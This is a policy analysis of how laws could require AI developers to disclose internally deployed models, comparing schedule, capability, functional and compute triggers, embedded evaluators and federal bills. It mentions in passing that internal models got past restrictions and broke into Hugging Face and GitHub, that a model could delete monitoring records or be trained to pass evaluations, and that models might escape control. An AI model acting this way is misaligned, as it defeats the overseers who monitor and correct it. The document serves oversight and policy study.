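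Auditors have their own weaknesses. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan pointed out that evaluators' contracts with the companies they evaluate can create a conflict of interest, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). An evaluator who displeases a client may not get the next contract. Companies can also exclude important questions from an investigation, as OpenAI did with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face attack. In September, more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter calling for standards for independent evaluators.

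The White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September also provides for outside auditors, who would assess whether a company's controls work and whose reports an independent committee of its board would oversee. But National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the accord is voluntary, does not specify what an auditor must test and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. The audits might help directors control their company, but they would not show a regulator whether a confidential summary was accurate.

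### What developers publish without being asked

Developers publish some information about internal use that SB 53 would let them share only with the state. Anthropic's risk reports are the fullest regular example. The August 2026 edition gave the company's view of how much AI had sped up its research, a subject on which the law requires no public figures.

Company frameworks also cover internal use, which SB 53 now requires of large developers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 extended its testing to significant agents that the company uses only internally, if they substantially advance what its systems can do. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal deployment of models that reach certain levels of ability in AI research. Both documents set general rules, and neither lists the models the company is running.

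| Disclosure | What it covers | Does it name an unreleased model? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card and risk update, April 2026 | Testing, risks and internal access | Yes: Mythos Preview, on the day Anthropic announced partner access |
| Anthropic's incident review, July 2026 | Three break-ins during tests | It does not name the internal research model |
| Anthropic's figures for August 2026 | AI's share of research work, and monitoring of agents | No: the figures cover its models as a group |
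| OpenAI's posts on Astra, August and September 2026 | Possible, then confirmed, critical cyber capability | Yes: GPT-6 Astra, 27 days before the first announced outside use |
| OpenAI's accounts of the Hugging Face and GitHub incidents | How internal models got past restrictions | No: OpenAI describes the unreleased models only by their purpose |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, 2025 versions | Rules for internal deployment | No |

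In these cases, the companies named unreleased models that outsiders would soon be able to use, but not those used only internally. This fits their commercial incentives, since naming a model does little harm to a company that is about to announce it. Voluntary disclosure is therefore least specific about the models that will never require a transparency report.

Published figures can help officials check confidential reports. If a company tells investors and the public that AI leads a quarter of its research, but its confidential summary to the state describes internal use as limited, officials have a reason to ask questions. They can make this comparison only while the company keeps publishing such figures, which SB 53 does not require.

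## Proposals to extend disclosure to internal deployment

A rule requiring developers to disclose internal use must specify what triggers the duty. Release comes too late, and internal use may have no clear start date. Reformers have suggested using a calendar date, a test result, the work a model does or the amount of computing it uses. Some would place duties on the company regardless of which models it has. Others would send in outside evaluators instead of waiting for reports.

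### A published report on a fixed schedule

Charnock and colleagues propose a public report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. The report would describe that use at a high level. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 also required regular publication, but let each company choose the interval.

When reports are due on a schedule, nobody has to decide when an experiment became deployment, because the company reports on whatever models its staff are using. But the company still chooses when to start using a model, and it could keep one out of public view for almost three months by opening it to staff the day after a report. The rule on significant changes might require an earlier report, though the company would judge what was significant. Legislators could expose this tactic, at least afterwards, by requiring companies to include in each report the date staff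 first got access to each model.

The term "high-level" leaves more room for evasion. A company could truthfully write that its researchers use several unreleased models without revealing that one is far more capable than the others.

Kwon and Casper, who compare options without endorsing any, describe a form of confidential disclosure that would go further than SB 53's quarterly summaries. Companies would send officials the evaluation data and methods behind their conclusions. The law would set criteria for an adequate assessment, and officials would follow a set procedure when a company reported certain capabilities or levels of risk. The government would need secure storage and expert staff. Officials could then check a company's claims, but the public would learn no more than it does now.

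### A capability crossed in testing

In October 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dean Ball, a policy analyst, proposed in *Time* that companies should tell the public when they first observe a major new capability in a model, as measured against each company's own safety plan. The amendment that Senator Wiener accepted in July 2025 closely resembled this proposal, except that the notice would have gone to California's Attorney General.

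*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also proposes that developers rapidly inform their home governments of any potentially catastrophic risk that emerged or grew because of capabilities developed through AI-accelerated research. The condition about AI-accelerated research may have excluded many models in 2025, but it would exclude few at Anthropic now, because Claude has a part in almost all research and development there.

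Kwon and Casper list capabilities that could trigger a new assessment, including sophisticated deception, autonomous work beyond set limits, and advanced abilities in biology or chemistry. A pattern of worrying incidents or a model's use in a new high-stakes task could also trigger one.

A company could delay the disclosure duty by delaying the test. It could also set a high threshold, test the model without the tools that make it most effective, or train it to pass the evaluation. A law could require tests at fixed intervals and let officials approve the thresholds, but the thresholds would need updating as models improved.

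Test results can also be uncertain. OpenAI took 25 days to confirm that GPT-6 Astra had a critical cyber capability after first being unable to rule it out. If a duty began only when a company concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the company could keep investigating without disclosing anything. A duty that began when the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold would apply earlier but produce more false alarms.

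This trigger also misses models that are dangerous mainly because of their permissions. A model might fall below every threshold and still be able to delete the records that staff use to monitor other systems.

### The work a model does

Under Kwon and Casper's functional option, a disclosure duty would begin when a system did consequential work that the company relied on, had access to sensitive infrastructure, or ran with reduced safeguards, whatever the company called the activity. A model that wrote training code for its successor could then count as deployed even if the company classed the project as research. Legislators could put this test in a statute or let a regulator define it. They would still have to decide who receives the information and what it contains.

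In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, published by the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that safeguards must address "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases. Applied to disclosure, this principle favours duties that begin when a model is used, because a company can use a model in risky ways without ever planning to sell it.

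A test based only on reliance would not have covered the research model that broke into Hugging Face, while one that also included reduced safeguards would have. But the broader test would also cover many routine experiments with helpful-only models, so a company might have to report dozens of short, low-risk experiments.

A company could also deny that it relied on a model. It might have an employee approve each change the model made, perhaps after a glance, and argue that the employee was responsible for the work. Permissions are easier to check than reliance, because an inspector can look up whether a model has permission to launch a training run but would have to judge from how the company works whether it relies on the model.

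The governance measures in Stix and colleagues' report would create some of the records such an inspector needs. Each company would extend its safety policies to internal use and set rules on who may use a model and for what purpose. A dedicated team and an oversight board would supervise internal deployment, and the company would plan for emergencies with the government. If the board had to approve each important new use, its minutes would show when that use began. But the company would run this process itself, so officials would need access to the minutes to rely on them.

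### The computing a model uses

Kwon and Casper's mechanical alternative is to limit the total computing that a company may use for inference (running a trained model) before it complies with the law. An official could compare the computing used with the limit, without deciding whether the work was research. The limit would also restrict how much anyone could do with the model before the required security measures were in place.

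As an illustration, suppose the limit is 10^23 operations and the model performs 10^12 operations for each token, a piece of text usually shorter than a word. The company could then process 100 billion (10^11) tokens before the duty begins. If 2,000 employees each used a million tokens a day, they would reach the limit in 50 days. If 30,000 agents each used a million a day, they would reach it in just over three days. The more work a company automates, the sooner it would reach the limit.

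A company could evade a limit on each model by creating a new variant whenever a model neared the limit. Counting all variants together would prevent this, but the law would then need to define when a variant becomes a new model. Checking the count would also require reliable records. If a developer rents computers from a cloud provider, the provider might supply the records, but a developer with its own data centres would hold the only copy.

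Kwon and Casper identify a trade-off between the functional and mechanical approaches. Functional tests target the uses that create risk, but depend on company reports that regulators cannot easily verify. Mechanical thresholds are easier to verify but may not track risk. For example, a model could use an enormous amount of computing to summarise every email in a large company without endangering anyone, while an agent could disable a security system using almost none.

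A law could require a company to disclose what work an internally deployed model did and what permissions it had once the model had used a set amount of computing. The company could then no longer choose the disclosure date by deciding when it had begun to rely on the model. A brief period of risky use before the threshold would still escape notice, so the law would also need a separate duty to report incidents.

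Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) proposes that developers commit at least 75% of their computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public, leaving at most a quarter for internal self-improvement. This would restrict research, but checking compliance would require companies to show evaluators how they divide their computing power and to separate inference for customers from inference for their own researchers.

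### Duties on the company

If a law regulates the company that builds AI models, it doesn't need to specify which model triggers a duty. Anthropic published a framework along these lines in June 2026 and has since shared a draft federal bill with members of Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or who spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

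The spending test would close a gap in SB 53. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $2 billion in research spending falls below California's revenue threshold for large developers but would meet Anthropic's proposed spending threshold. It could still try to avoid coverage by dividing the spending among related companies or classifying some of it as something else, unless the law counted the whole group's spending and defined "AI research."

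The draft bill would require covered companies to test models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and its models. If they found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours.

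The department could ask a federal judge in Washington to block a model's release or use. It would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Because the power would cover use as well as release, it could apply to internal models that their developers never intended to release.

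The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. If it displaced SB 53's quarterly summaries without requiring an equivalent, officials could lose regular information about internal use. The evaluators' reviews might make up for this, depending on how much the evaluators had to tell officials when they found no imminent danger.

An earlier federal proposal also concerned development instead of release. In September 2024, the Department of Commerce proposed requiring companies to report on the development of frontier models and on large computing clusters (Insurance Journal, 2024). Companies would also have reported their cybersecurity measures and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. The department based the proposal on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump revoked in January 2025 before the department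 had adopted a final rule.

Securities law can also lead companies to disclose information about internal use. *Iron Makes Iron*, from Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, quotes an amended filing that Anthropic made before its planned public share offering. The company disclosed that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. The share offering triggered this filing, so a developer that stayed private would not have to make one like it. Such filings are also meant for investors, who may not need to know about a danger that would fall mainly on other people.

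### AI's part in building new models

Under another group of proposals, companies would report how much AI contributes to their research. In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework requiring companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The disclosures would give the federal government a closer view of AI's role in this work. At the time, a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

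*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation in August 2026, calls for binding federal standards for each developer's safety framework, along with outside assurance and transparency. It warns against letting companies be the only ones who can tell whether the standards still fit the most advanced models. This helps explain why the government would want information about internal deployment. If the best models are unreleased, officials who see only products on sale may write standards for models that are already out of date.

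The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends that companies and industry bodies publish information about trends and risks in automated research. It also calls for Congress to require transparency about how companies manage those risks, along with incident reporting and whistleblower protection. To help the government understand this information, it recommends at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that works with companies on testing.

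A company could comply with such a duty and still mislead by choosing a convenient measure. For example, Anthropic's figure for the share of new code that Claude writes is far higher than its figure for the share of research that Claude leads. A company could report the first kind of figure to appear advanced or the second to appear cautious. Legislators would therefore have to specify common measures. One might be the share of AI-written changes that a person reviews, because that share could fall as the number of changes grows.

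OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), its blueprint for a federal framework, acknowledges early signs of AI accelerating its own development. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objects that the blueprint's most important requirements depend on methods that do not yet exist, including metrics for loss of control and for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. There is also no established body of certified assessors. The institute expects the methods and the body of assessors to take years to build.

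Companies use AI in many ordinary parts of development. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to tell routine AI development from true self-improvement and which arrangements need stronger safeguards. A disclosure duty could begin before anyone settles these questions, since a company can report that a model launches training runs without deciding whether that counts as self-improvement. A duty to stop or obtain permission would need a clearer line between the two.

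Ball, who now works at OpenAI, supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development but worries that fear of self-improvement will lead governments to restrict useful work. In an earlier Hyperdimensional post, *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, he opposed imposing safety and security standards at that time because he doubted that policymakers could design them well. That is a better argument against technical standards than against disclosure, because policymakers who know too little to write good rules have a reason to ask for more information first.

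### Evaluators inside the company

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed inspection instead of publication in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it. Embedded evaluators could begin work on a model before its release, without waiting for a threshold or a reporting date.

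What the public learns from outside evaluators depends on the terms of their access. For example, Anthropic gave METR's staff extensive access for a study of research at the company, published in November 2026. They concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Outsiders could not have measured this from released products alone. But Anthropic redacted so much from the public version that critics questioned its rigour, according to Hyperdimensional. Some also attributed the faster progress to Anthropic's rapidly growing spending on computing.

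A company could evade this kind of oversight by hiding certain projects from the evaluators, forbidding them to speak, or replacing any who caused trouble. Embedded evaluators would be harder to mislead if they could choose what to examine and had a legal duty to report serious dangers. Anthropic's draft bill includes a reporting duty, though only for imminent risks of the listed kinds.

Townhall describes the White House accord of September 2026 as an agreement to embed evaluators in each company. But the accord's terms for outside auditors are vague, so companies could fulfil it in very different ways. An auditor who visits once a year would see much less than an evaluator who works there every day.

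The federal government also has a voluntary testing arrangement, but it is tied to release. Trump's executive order of June 2026 asked companies to give officials access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither side has to publish the results or disclose that a company took part. The timetable would not cover a model that a company never planned to release.

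Kwon and Casper describe a broader form of continuing oversight. Companies would keep auditable records of evaluations, incidents and changes to their systems, while regulators would have periodic access and perhaps automated monitoring of their own. This suits models that change every week, but it costs more than collecting reports and requires inspectors who can understand what they see.

### The state of the federal bills

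Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its draft law, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Congress had not yet passed a federal AI law. The article also mentions the FRONTIER Act, a competing bill introduced in the House that summer. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law & AI, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

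The Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, is a 269-page discussion draft. It includes disclosure duties for frontier developers, a form of outside audit and whistleblower protection, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* compares its transparency rules to those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. If the draft also uses their definition of "deploy", public reports would remain tied to release nationwide. Members of both parties supported the draft, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours.

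Two other measures would involve the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers. The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would have the FTC decide what developers of high-impact models must disclose to the commission and to the public, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026). The disclosures would include summaries of training data and whether companies collect users' data, information that relates more to consumers than to internal use. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, September 2026) describes a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure by certain AI companies.

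In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a framework for catastrophic AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

| Proposal | Main source of information | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Code, data and weights on request | Introduced in the Senate in September 2025; in the Commerce Committee as of January 2026 |
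| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Disclosures that the FTC would specify | Announced in March 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Developers' disclosures and outside audits | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Not described by The Straits Times | Introduced in the House in summer 2026 |
| Senate disclosure measure | Disclosures that the FTC would enforce | Reported in September 2026 |
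| Anthropic's draft bill | Public reports, incident reports and outside reviews | Private draft, November 2026 |

Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will then hold at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so even if every Democrat supported it, four Republicans would have to join them. Overriding a presidential veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives.

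Wiblin, who favours stronger regulation, sees signs of broad support for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting to Congress. A reporting law could cover internal models without defining deployment, but officials would learn of a problem only after it had happened. The law would also need to define incidents more broadly than SB 53 does to ensure that companies reported break-ins like the one at Hugging Face.

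Whichever trigger Congress chose, it would need penalties that worked before release. Kwon and Casper suggest fines scaled to revenue, a ban on external deployment until a company shows that its internal use complies, and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. The ban would have little effect on a company with no plans to release a model, and the fines would be small for a developer funded by investors that had little revenue. Personal liability could deter executives at both kinds of company, but prosecutors would have to prove that the executives knew their statements were false.

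### The dated example under three triggers

In the earlier example, a developer starts using a model internally on 1 February 2027, gives partners access on 1 June and releases it on 1 September. The proposals do not supply all the dates needed to apply them, so the comparison relies on these assumptions:

- For the schedule, the company published its last report on 1 January. Reports come every 90 days, and each must mention any new unreleased model in use.
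- For the capability trigger, the model first crosses a threshold in a test on 15 March.
- For the functional trigger, the company lets the model launch training runs without approval from 22 February. The regulator treats this as consequential work that the company relies on.
- For both the capability and functional triggers, the company has 15 days to tell officials and 30 days to tell the public.

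The table shows the latest date on which a compliant company could first inform each group. The numbers in brackets are days after internal use began. The first row assumes, as before, that the developer assesses the risk in February and sends its summary at the end of the quarter.

| Rule | Officials | Public |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 as enacted | 31 March (58), though the summary need not name the model | 1 June (120) or 1 September (212), depending on whether partner access counts |
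| Schedule | 1 April (59) | 1 April (59) |
| Capability | 30 March (57) | 14 April (72) |
| Functional, if reliance begins on 22 February | 9 March (36) | 24 March (51) |
| Functional, if reliance begins on 1 May | 16 May (104) | 31 May (119) |

The last row shows what would happen if the company persuaded the regulator that the February work was only a trial and that the company began to rely on the model on 1 May. The public would then find out one day before partners got access. The report would come 68 days later than if the February work had counted as relying on the model.

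A capability trigger could make the deadline even earlier. If the model had crossed the threshold during training on 20 January, the company would have had to tell officials by 4 February, three days after internal use began. If the model had never crossed a threshold, this trigger would not have required a report, however much work the model did.

The schedule gives the most predictable result. Even if the company had published its previous report on 31 January, the next would be due on 1 May, 89 days after internal use began. In this example, though, officials would learn of the model a day later than SB 53's quarterly summary could reach them, although they would have clearer notice that it existed.

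A law could combine the triggers and require a report on whichever date came first. Under the original assumptions, the functional trigger would lead to disclosure to officials on 9 March and to the public on 24 March. If the company disputed that it relied on the model and the model crossed no threshold, the scheduled report would still reach both by 1 April.
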